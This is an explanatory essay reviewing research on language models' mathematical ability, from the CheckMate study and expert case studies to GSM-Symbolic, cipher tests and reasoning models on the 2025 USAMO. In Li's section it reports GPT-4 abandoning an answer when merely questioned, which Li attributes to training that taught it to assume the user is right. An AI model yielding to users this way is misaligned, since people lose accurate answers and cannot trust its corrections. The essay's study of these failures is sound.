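The volunteers used CheckMate, a website built for the study, between 7 and 24 April 2023. They ranged from undergraduates to professors, and the researchers recruited them through the Cambridge mathematics department's mailing list, a forum for users of Lean, and friends at other universities. The 54 problems came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, with nine from each of six areas. One was to prove that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean.

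Each participant chose an area and worked on a different problem with each of three OpenAI models: InstructGPT (an older model not designed for conversation), ChatGPT and GPT-4. The website hid the models' names and shuffled their order. Participants could send up to 20 messages per problem, and then gave every reply two scores from 0 to 6. For correctness, 6 meant completely correct, 1 meant completely wrong, and 0 meant the reply contained no mathematics. For helpfulness to a student, 6 meant definitely helpful, 3 meant unlikely to help or hurt, and 0 meant actively harmful.

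The resulting dataset, MathConverse, has 261 rated exchanges from 25 entries. The researchers stored no identifying information, so some people may have taken part more than once. Participants tried about three problems each and sent an average of 3.4 messages per problem. Only 16 entries covered all three models. Participants who ranked the models placed GPT-4 first most often and never last.

The table gives the average correctness score in each area, with the number of problems in brackets.

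| Area | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | 3.11 (7) | 5.29 (6) | 5.65 (7) |
| Topology | 4.50 (3) | 4.73 (4) | 5.62 (3) |
| Probability | 3.61 (5) | 4.20 (5) | 4.88 (6) |
| Group theory | 1.77 (2) | 4.00 (2) | 3.83 (3) |
| Algebra | 5.00 (2) | 4.56 (4) | 3.71 (3) |
| Number theory | 3.16 (5) | 3.55 (6) | 3.15 (5) |

GPT-4 did well in linear algebra and topology, but no better than InstructGPT in number theory. These comparisons are weak because each average comes from a handful of problems, and the models did not all get the same ones. A participant may also have asked a model harder questions after it handled the easy ones.

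### Correct replies and helpful replies

The correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.83, so participants usually found the replies they considered correct helpful too. The correlation may be somewhat inflated because the same person gave both scores, one right after the other.

Some replies were wrong but useful. One participant rated a GPT-4 reply 2 for correctness, meaning it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. The reply had the structure of a correct proof and mentioned the rank-nullity theorem, which the proof needed. Other replies were correct but not very useful. When someone asked how to find a certain polynomial, GPT-4 gave general advice about working out its degree and roots, then asked for more information. Another participant asked what a B-algebra was and got a definition that was probably correct but of little use, because ProofWiki used the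 term in an unusual sense.

In over 90% of cases, participants began by asking for a definition, asking a general question, pasting in the whole problem or requesting help with a single step. Those with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the problem. Participants found definitions to be among the most helpful replies, which agrees with the GHOSTS results on recall.

The models were much worse at using corrections. Typically, a participant pointed out an error, and the model apologised but gave another answer without the correction. Collins and colleagues call these exchanges "frustration cycles". Participants tended to stop either when both scores were above 4 or when both were below 2.

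The study's helpfulness scores are participants' opinions of the replies. The study didn't measure whether participants ended up with a correct proof, or whether they would have found one faster alone.

### Wrong answers that users accepted

Before each problem, participants rated their confidence that they could solve it alone, with 3 meaning that they might be able to. Some who gave a 3 or less later rated wrong replies as completely correct. William Hart, a number theorist on the research team, explained the errors in three of these replies. One assumed that a matrix was its own transpose, which is true only of symmetric matrices. In another, only some of the terms in a sum were clearly divisible by 4, but the argument needed more than that.

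GPT-4 made a similar mistake about divisibility in a conversation with Hart. The problem was to show that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no whole-number solutions with m and n greater than 1. GPT-4 noted that a must be odd, wrote it as 2k + 1 and expanded the power:

aⁿ = (2k + 1)ⁿ = 1 + 2kn + 4s.

Here 4s stands for the remaining terms, each divisible by 4. Hart thought this showed some planning. But GPT-4 then wrote 1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ, leaving out the extra 1 in the original equation. Hart called this a step that a human might overlook. When he asked GPT-4 to check its work, it apologised and wrote a new proof, which wrongly stated that 2kn is also divisible by 4. For example, 2kn is 6 when k = 1 and n = 3.

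Even with correct algebra, looking at divisibility by 4 would have settled only some cases. If n is even, aⁿ is an odd square and so one more than a multiple of 4. That makes 1 + aⁿ two more than a multiple of 4, so it can't be 4, 8, 16 or any higher power of 2. But if a = 3 and n = 3, then 1 + aⁿ = 28, which is divisible by 4. For odd n and positive a, one can use the factorisation

1 + aⁿ = (1 + a)(aⁿ⁻¹ − aⁿ⁻² + … − a + 1).

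The second bracket is made up of n odd terms, so it is odd. The only odd factor of a power of 2 is 1, so the bracket must equal 1, which makes aⁿ = a and therefore a = 1. Then 2ᵐ = 2, but m has to be greater than 1. (If n is odd and a is negative, the left side is zero or less.)

In comments collected about a month later, one participant admitted to often being too lazy to check long proofs. While this participant was working on approximating numbers by fractions, a model gave an error estimate stronger than the standard one. The participant discovered that it was false only when reviewing the finished conversation.

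Since participants marked their own conversations and nobody marked them again, the correctness averages may be too high. Collins and colleagues recommended sending the conversations to outside graders and testing students who had not already solved the problems.

### Hart and the nested square root

Hart also asked GPT-4 to show that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))).

To prove this, let F(2) be the whole expression, F(3) the square root that is multiplied by 2, F(4) the one multiplied by 3, and so on. Then

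F(n) = √(1 + n·F(n + 1)).

The formula F(n) = n + 1 fits, because (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1 = 1 + n(n + 2). The whole expression therefore equals F(2) = 3. For example, 3 = √(1 + 2·4), 4 = √(1 + 3·5) and 5 = √(1 + 4·6).

A full proof needs one more step, because other sequences fit the same relation. Starting with F(2) = 4, for example, gives F(3) = 7.5. We have to show that if the expression is cut off after more and more roots, its value approaches 3. Suppose that it stops at the number N, so that the next root, which should be N + 2, is replaced by 1. This divides it by N + 2. Dividing x by some t greater than 1 divides √(1 + nx) by at most √t, so each of the N − 1 surrounding roots shrinks the error. The final value is 3 divided by at most

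(N + 2)^(1/2ᴺ⁻¹),

which approaches 1 very quickly. Stopping at N = 10 already gives about 2.99.

GPT-4 wrote the correct relation, with a in place of F, but labelled the whole expression a(1) instead of a(2). Hart's prompt had an unnecessary "1 ×" in front of the first root, which may have contributed to the error. GPT-4 then gave an induction argument that only derived the relation from itself, and wrote that there was no simple way to finish.

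Hart suggested starting from the known value, calculating the next ones and looking for a pattern. GPT-4 started from a(1) = 3, correctly calculated 8, 31.5 and about 330.4, and found no pattern. The same calculation starting from a(2) = 3 would have given 4, 5 and 6.

When Hart said that the relations were wrong, GPT-4 made each term depend on the one before it instead of the one after, which was worse. It finally wrote that it could not prove the statement. Hart concluded that "high school algebra" often limited GPT-4 more than the depth of the mathematics did. He reports numerical errors in other attempts, but the main problem in this conversation was the wrong starting index.

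A harder problem was to show that every irrational number ξ has infinitely many fractions p/q that differ from it by less than 1/(√5·q²). GPT-4 sensibly used continued fractions, which produce a sequence of good approximations. But its argument needed the denominator to grow by a factor of more than √5, about 2.24, from one approximation to the next. This fails for the golden ratio, whose denominators are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each at most twice the one before.

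Hart asked why such a jump had to occur. GPT-4 replied that otherwise the denominators would grow at most exponentially, which it claimed contradicts the fact that they grow at least linearly. There is no contradiction, since exponential growth is faster than linear growth.

GPT-4 did better on standard results. It proved that (a + b)ᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ leave the same remainder when divided by a prime p. It also gave a nearly perfect proof of Euler's theorem, a basic result about remainders. Hart thought this was probably because the training data contained many proofs of Euler's theorem.

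### Li's changes to familiar problems

Wenda Li, an expert in formal mathematics, asked GPT-4 to prove that, for every k > 0, a random quantity lies at least k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k², which is Chebyshev's inequality. GPT-4's proof was circular because it cited Chebyshev's inequality and restated it with different letters. Li was more interested, however, in whether GPT-4 could apply the result to particular numbers.

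GPT-4 correctly answered that the result holds for k = 2, √2 and √2 − 1. For k = √2 − 2, it answered that the inequality does not apply because k is negative, since √2 is less than 2. The inequality can fail for negative k. If k is −2, every outcome is at least k standard deviations from the mean, so the probability is 1, but 1/k² is 1/4.

Li then tried k = (√2 − 2)², which is about 0.34. GPT-4 correctly answered that k was positive but gave its value as 0.17. When Li asked whether it was sure, GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to k = 0. Later in the same reply, it calculated k as 0.343 and concluded that it was positive. Li suspected that training on human feedback had taught the model to assume that the user is right. If so, questioning an answer would be an unreliable way to test it, since the model could change a correct answer too.

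In Li's other example, GPT-4 had to prove that the logarithm of a to base b is irrational if a and b are positive whole numbers and no positive power of a equals a positive power of b. GPT-4 assumed that the logarithm was a fraction p/q, which gives b^p = a^q and contradicts the assumption about powers. Li called this answer perfect, but it overlooks the case a = 1, where the logarithm is 0 and therefore rational.

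Li then asked whether the proof still worked if a and b could be any positive real numbers. GPT-4 said that it did, and Li agreed. But the proof fails in that case because p can be negative. For example, if a = 1/4 and b = 2, positive powers of a are below 1 and positive powers of b are above 1, so they are never equal. Yet the logarithm of 1/4 to base 2 is −2, which is rational.

In its next reply, GPT-4 gave this same logarithm as an example of a negative one, but it didn't point out that the example refuted its earlier claim, and Li didn't notice. In the journal version, *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (2024), Li still says that GPT-4 "can correctly assess whether loosening certain assumptions breaks the proof". Even an expert, not just an unsure participant, can miss an error in a tidy proof.

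### Gowers and the search for examples

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, asked GPT-4 for objects with unusual combinations of properties. Such questions were unlikely to be in its training data, and he could adjust them to find where it began to fail.

Gowers first asked GPT-4 for a set of at least five prime numbers, with the size of the set equal to its smallest member. GPT-4 correctly gave 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 rather than the obvious 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. Gowers suspected that it chose this set because the numbers are equally spaced, which makes the set a standard example in articles about primes.

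Gowers then asked for a set with at least six members. GPT-4 gave 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, wrote that the set has six members and a minimum of 7, and concluded that the two numbers are equal. Adding any prime larger than 23 would have solved the problem. When Gowers pointed out that 6 is not 7, GPT-4 tried to prove that no such set exists.

Gowers noticed that GPT-4 tended to state an example first and justify it afterwards. A mathematician would usually work out what the conditions require and use this to narrow the search. In this case, the smallest member must be a prime of at least 6, so one can choose 7 and then take seven primes. Published mathematics often gives an example, then checks that it works, and leaves out how the writer found it. A model trained on such text therefore has many finished examples to learn from but few searches. Gowers tried asking GPT-4 for a general strategy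 first, but this helped only somewhat.

In another question, GPT-4 easily found a network of eight points, each joined to exactly three others, by using the corners and edges of a cube. When each point had to be joined to five others, it first said that no such network exists, because adding up the connections at each point gives 40, which it said was odd. After Gowers corrected this, it listed some points A as joined to B without listing B as joined to A. It eventually found a correct network, which Gowers put down partly to luck. One solution is to put the eight points in a ring and join each to every other point except its two neighbours, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 connections per point.

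Gowers also found that GPT-4 was good at differentiation but bad at arithmetic. He suggested that this was because its training text contains many more step-by-step examples of differentiation. Textbooks show each step of differentiating a product, but writers usually give only the result of a multiplication. His explanation fits the earlier finding that models learned to add long numbers after training on written steps, but he did not test it.

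### Evidence for and against repetition

Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce text that looks right without understanding it. In mathematics, this would mean that GPT-4 imitated the look of proofs in its training data.

One of Gowers's questions supports this view particularly well. He asked GPT-4 for the integral of x³ cos x from −1 to 1, which is 0 because the function is odd: changing the sign of x changes the sign of the result, so the two halves cancel. He then asked about x² − 1/3, whose integral over the same interval is also 0. GPT-4 calculated this correctly, but when Gowers asked for a simple reason, it said that this function was odd too. Its "proof" included the line

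x² − 1/3 = −(x² − 1/3).

When an integral like this is zero, the simple reason is usually that the function is odd. GPT-4 gave that reason, but the function was not odd.

Other answers are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 identified that √2 − 2 is negative and why that mattered. In another test, Gowers asked for whole numbers a and b so that the sequence 1, 3, a, 7, 9, b, 13, 15 increases, but not in equal steps. GPT-4 first tried 5 and 11, which complete the obvious pattern, then calculated the differences, found they were all equal and changed 11 to 12.

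GPT-4 also handled an accidental mistake in a CheckMate problem. The problem was to show that nˣ + nʸ = nᶻ has solutions only when n = 2, but the statement did not exclude n = 0. When participants gave it this statement, GPT-4 either pointed out the solution n = 0 or said it was looking for non-trivial solutions.

The evidence suggests that GPT-4 could do some reasoning rather than only repeat memorised answers, but that it often gave the usual answer to a certain kind of question without checking that it applied. Collins and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between the scores and the number of Google results for each theorem's name, though this number is only a rough measure of how often a theorem appeared in the training data.

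The case studies can't show how common either behaviour was, because the experts chose the questions, some of them to trick GPT-4, and sometimes supplied much of the solution. For example, Gowers asked whether one can match all fractions with the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 while keeping them in order. One can, by choosing the matches one at a time so that each new pair fits the order of the earlier ones. GPT-4 repeatedly said this was impossible, and sketched the right argument only after Gowers asked why one could not insist on keeping the order at each step. Experiments that change many problems in a controlled way provide better evidence about memorisation.

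### A later collaboration

Later work has moved from textbook exercises to research. In *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025), researchers worked with an AI system to produce a rigorous proof in homogenization theory, which studies how materials with a fine internal structure behave on a large scale. The system still misapplied theorems and misunderstood assumptions, and the researchers relied on their expertise and judgement to guide the work. The study covers a single problem and doesn't show how people would fare if they couldn't check the answers themselves, as was the case for some CheckMate participants.

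## Experiments on why scores fall as tasks get harder

A proof exercise from Rudin's textbook has a longer answer than a request for a definition, fewer books contain that answer, and the solver may have to find an idea that the question doesn't mention. The GHOSTS averages can't show which of these differences lowered the marks. Other researchers tried to change one of them at a time, mostly using questions with short answers that a program could check.

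### Longer calculations

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers of up to five digits. Multiplying larger numbers takes more steps but no new ideas. Accuracy fell from almost perfect on the smallest problems to close to zero on the largest. When both numbers had three digits, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%.

The simplest explanation is that errors accumulate. If a task has n steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95,

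0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

A model can therefore be good at every step and still fail most long tasks. A small improvement at each step can also greatly increase the chance of finishing. Raising the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 99% increases the chance of completing 50 steps from 8% to about 60%.

This formula doesn't fit the multiplication results very well. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, so GPT-4's 59% accuracy would correspond to a p of about 0.943 per product. Two five-digit numbers take 25 products, which would give an accuracy of 0.943²⁵, or about 23%, but accuracy on the largest problems was close to zero. Some steps, such as adding five rows with carries, may be harder than others, or the models may not have been doing long multiplication.

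Dziri and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. Wrong answers often had the right first and last digits, which a model can get without doing the full calculation. For example, 412 × 623 must end in 6, because 2 × 3 = 6, and it probably begins with 2, because 400 × 600 is 240,000. The middle digits of the answer, 256,676, depend on nearly all the rest of the calculation.

Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out long multiplication didn't help with larger problems either, although models that Nye and colleagues had trained on written-out addition could solve somewhat longer sums. Dziri and colleagues then continued the training long after accuracy had levelled off, in two runs that cost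 $90,000, and saw no improvement. They could not repeat this training with GPT-4.

When Dziri and colleagues marked the models' written working line by line, they usually found more lines that calculated correctly with wrong numbers from earlier lines than lines with fresh mistakes. They concluded that the models could do single steps but could not plan and combine them. This doesn't quite follow, because one wrong digit near the beginning spoils every line that depends on it. Someone who understood long multiplication but occasionally slipped would show the same pattern. The researchers also found that, on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. In those cases the working can't be how the model arrived at the answer. They suspected that it had memorised many products.

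They also proved that accuracy must collapse on long tasks, under certain assumptions. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and c the chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step. If s is the chance of being right so far, then in the simplest case the chance of being right after one more step is

(1 − ε)s + c(1 − s).

When c = 0, this gives pⁿ, where p = 1 − ε. When c is above 0, the chance approaches c/(c + ε) as the task gets longer. With ε = 0.05, that limit is about 2% if c is 0.001 and 90% if c is 0.45.

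Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than ε because they were thinking of a model that returns to the right number by luck. A model that checks its working and corrects mistakes can have a much larger c, so the result doesn't rule out such a model getting long calculations right.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length another way, by adding clauses to school word problems from the GSM8K collection. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second extra clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which makes it $18. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a small Google model and three OpenAI models from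 2024.

| Model | One clause fewer | Standard length | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

The reasoning model o1-preview did as well on the longest problems as on the shortest. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the increasingly steep fall in other models' scores was a sign of pattern matching. But a solver who reasoned correctly and made occasional mistakes would also do worse, because one extra clause can add several operations. The standard phone problem takes a subtraction, two multiplications and an addition, and the first extra clause adds one more of each.

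### Common and rare tasks

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that a language model would pass one task and fail another that takes the same number of steps when the first is much more common in text. Length can't explain such a difference, but training can. Models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so they get far more practice at common tasks.

One of their tests used ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, but writers often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, and a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 also decoded at least half of the sentences with a shift of 13, which internet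 forums use to hide spoilers, and less than 3% with any other shift.

The same thing happened with arithmetic. Multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so this calculation appears often in text. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder but has no special use. GPT-4 got 33% right on the first task and none on the second. The gap remained, at 44% and 0%, when both tasks had the same set of correct answers, so it did not come from one task having more common numbers as answers.

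McCoy and colleagues also found that GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Reverse order is probably harder for people too, so this result alone proves little. But GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%). In a large public collection of web text, the phrase "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as the phrase for the reverse, while the terms for ascending and descending order are about equally common.

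That collection is only a stand-in for OpenAI's undisclosed training data. Its frequencies also don't perfectly match GPT-4's scores, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The tests also may not show how large the effect was in GHOSTS, where ChatGPT usually wrote out some working. McCoy and colleagues expected written working to improve some of the rare-task scores, but thought this would not affect their claims.

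Models also did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences in which each letter had been shifted 13 places, but only 13% of improbable ones. When it was wrong, it often replaced an unlikely answer with a more likely one. This is risky in mathematics, where the correct answer to an altered problem may look unusual.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. Most of the gap in scores between common and rare tasks disappeared. For example, GPT-4 had scored 76% at joining the first letters of a list of words and 3% at joining the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

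Scores that high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with i, o1-preview was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the sentences to decode were less likely, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. On two of the five kinds of task, it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare version. The longer reasoning seems to have partly compensated for a lack of familiarity.

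### Familiar questions with new numbers

A model that had memorised the answers to GSM8K would do worse if someone changed the numbers in the questions. In the main part of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They gave the originals and the 5,000 new versions to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

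The strongest models' scores changed little. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. Smaller models' scores fell more, with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini dropping from 88% to 82.1% and Gemma2-9b-it from 87% to 79.1%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had trained on the original questions. They also hypothesised that language models of the time copied reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

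The results table seems to contain copying errors. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version have identical averages and standard deviations on four of the five altered sets, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original problems. If those figures were right, changing the numbers in the problems would have raised Llama3-8b's score by almost 14 points.

Other researchers objected to the statistics. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that 100 original questions are too few to measure a small fall in scores. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, and a 95% interval around that score runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes its score on the new versions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also pointed out, in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, that the usual way of calculating error bars makes them too small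 on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The new versions were also harder in at least some cases, because they used larger numbers. One original question is about 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the remaining 14 are bouncy balls. The template chose totals between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original question. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated how often Phi-3.5-mini would get the three additions and subtractions right with the template's numbers:

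0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 0.82.

The estimate was 0.87 with numbers closer to the originals. This difference is nearly as large as the model's total drop of 5.9 points, but the calculation covers only one template.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that arithmetic errors were too rare to explain the lower scores. In Gemma2-9b-it's answers, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. On questions that take four equations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by about 8. They also argued that someone who had truly understood a question would get every version right or every version wrong, so chance should hardly matter. They accepted that, under their critics' assumptions, the falls were not statistically significant.

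Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models, all small enough to download and run. They compared each original question with its variants to account for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and after the researchers adjusted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

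The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. One did about equally well on old and new questions once it had to list the known quantities first, and another did so once it could write a program instead of calculating. Larger numbers had little or no effect on Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, and their scores no longer fell when the worked examples in the prompt had new wording. Długosz and colleagues could explain those two results only by patterns learned in training.

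The other 12 models may also have been affected, since a real change can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 original questions. Most models did worse on the new versions, but this could be because the originals, which were the same for every model, happened to be slightly easier. Memorisation probably helped some small models, but the experiment can't support a general conclusion about whether language models reason.

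Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated arithmetic from reasoning more carefully. They also started with 100 GSM8K questions, but raised the numbers in six stages, up to the millions. In one question, Judy teaches 5 dance classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday; in the most extreme version, she teaches 3,124,213 each weekday. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o translated the model's reasoning into a program and ran it. The mistake was classified as a calculation or copying error if the program gave the right answer, and as a logical error otherwise. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

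Logical errors rose by 14 percentage points for Google's small Gemma 2 2B between the first stage, which kept the same number of digits, and the last. They rose by about 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and hardly at all for GPT-4o. Every stage required the same method of solution, so the unfamiliar numbers seem to have disrupted the weaker models' choice of method as well as their arithmetic. The absurdity of the questions may have contributed, since a careful reader could suspect a misprint, but Shrestha and colleagues found that errors rose more over the first few stages than over the later, more absurd ones.

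Researchers have also altered harder problems. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) collects 522 problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, and for 100 of them a program can generate new versions with different constants, variables and wording. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes changes that leave the original method working from changes that make it fail. The GHOSTS calculation 101³ − 3·101² + 3·101 − 1, which equals (101 − 1)³, can illustrate the difference. If every 101 becomes 51, the same shortcut gives 50³. If only 3·101 becomes 2·101, the expression looks almost the same but is no longer a perfect cube. Its value is 999,899, but a model that followed the familiar pattern would answer 1,000,000.

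The second kind of change better tests whether a model applies a method without checking that it fits the problem. But as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes, it also makes the problem somewhat harder, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model had memorised the original.

### Irrelevant details

The most widely quoted result from *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant detail to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

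Such details lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the extra detail. This made little difference for several models, though some weaker ones improved a lot. The researchers concluded that models turned statements into operations without understanding them.

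*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions had not been released, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. Scores again fell sharply, but many of the added details could reasonably change the answer. One was that officials had later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers.

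Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged which details were irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. On these, the three models lost 0 to 2 points, which could be chance. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so newer training can't explain why it did so much better on the filtered questions. Ambiguous wording probably caused much of the fall in the rerun.

This is harder to say of the original study, because nobody outside Apple can check how many of its questions were ambiguous. The filter may also have been too strict, removing details that confuse models but not people. A second check by Opus kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the falls in scores were still indistinguishable from zero.

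At least one mistake in the original study has nothing to do with ambiguity. A question asked how much Liam should pay for school supplies at current prices, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

### Calculators and code

If wrong arithmetic were the main problem, a calculator would solve it. In the summer of 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 new problems in mathematics and science (*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, 2023). GPT-4 could use either Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations and looks up data, or Code Interpreter, which runs Python programs. Davis later gave the same problems to o1-preview without the plug-ins (*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, 2024).

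| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems by Davis | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 problems that need no calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 numerical problems by Aaronson | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

GPT-4 failed most of Davis's numerical problems even with tools. With Wolfram Alpha, it got 23 completely wrong, and Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of those failures to misunderstanding the problem or analyzing it incorrectly. A calculator can't correct these errors because it only evaluates the formula it is given.

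On the problems that need no calculation, random guessing would have scored about 22.6, not far below GPT-4's results. One problem is whether two people can live 100 miles apart if each lives 10 miles from Lake Michigan. They can, because the lake is about 300 miles long, but GPT-4 said no with each tool. It may have treated the lake as a point, in which case the two could live at most 20 miles apart.

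GPT-4 also had trouble using the tools. It queried Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War without success, although it could have given the date without the tool. In a problem about compound interest, the version with Code Interpreter did the repeated calculation itself instead of running a program, and got it wrong. Most of its unaided arithmetic was right, although it once treated $1449.46 as more than $1823.26.

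Davis and Aaronson were confident that the tools helped, but they did few tests of GPT-4 without them, so the scores don't show how much. In a cleaner comparison, Długosz and colleagues later had small models write a program for each school problem, and larger numbers no longer significantly lowered their scores. Code therefore removes the effect of large numbers on arithmetic, but the model still has to choose what to calculate.

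o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 without either tool, which suggests that this choice was the main obstacle. The margin is a little uncertain because Davis didn't count a sign error in a pendulum problem or an off-by-one error in the compound interest problem as wrong answers. He also tried only three of the 12 questions about whether three cities lie in clockwise order, and assumed that o1-preview would solve the rest by the same method. The problems had been online for a year, though Davis doubted that contamination mattered much.

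Most of the remaining mistakes involved spatial reasoning. For example, o1-preview gave the same answers about what an astronaut would see during an eclipse whether the astronaut was on the near side of the moon or the far side, where the moon hides the Earth.

### Matching the explanations to the 2023 results

Familiarity best explains why ChatGPT did well at recalling names and definitions, since many books contain them and the answers are short. It also fits mistakes such as giving "eigenvalues" for the spectrum, where ChatGPT chose the better-known of two related ideas.

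Accumulated errors explain many of the failures on school competition problems, most of which took several calculations. They can't explain why ChatGPT failed to integrate x²/2, which takes only one step. Familiarity may explain that mistake, because ChatGPT gave the correct integral of x² instead, and x² is probably much more common in textbooks. Running code would have prevented both kinds of mistake, provided that ChatGPT had written it to do the right calculation.

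Familiarity explains ChatGPT's worst textbook proofs better than length or arithmetic, neither of which accounts for them. Several of these proofs went wrong in the first line or two, and both the arguments that ChatGPT managed and its false counterexamples resembled textbook material. But this explanation is an inference from experiments on ciphers and school arithmetic, none of which tested proofs.

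Low scores on the olympiad problems are the hardest to explain in these ways. The chessboard problem, for example, has a short, widely available solution that needs almost no calculation. Mathematicians usually find an idea such as counting the black squares by trying several ideas and abandoning most of them.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of finding a correct answer. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This helps only if the model can identify the correct one. In GHOSTS, ChatGPT had only one reply and no hidden working in which to try ideas and discard them.

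## Reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens of working before they reply, so they can try an idea, find that it fails and start again. By early 2025, the best of them scored about as well as strong human contestants in competitions that require only numerical answers. That March, researchers began testing them on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires proofs. Every tested model released before the contest scored below 5%.

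### Training on answers that a program can check

Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The model writes several solutions to each of a collection of problems with known answers, each solution ending with a final answer in a marked box. A program compares the boxed answer with the correct one, typically giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of successful solutions more probable and those of the others less so.

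The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of this called group relative policy optimization for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. The method compares solutions to the same problem. If solution i earns the reward rᵢ, the training strengthens or weakens its tokens in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

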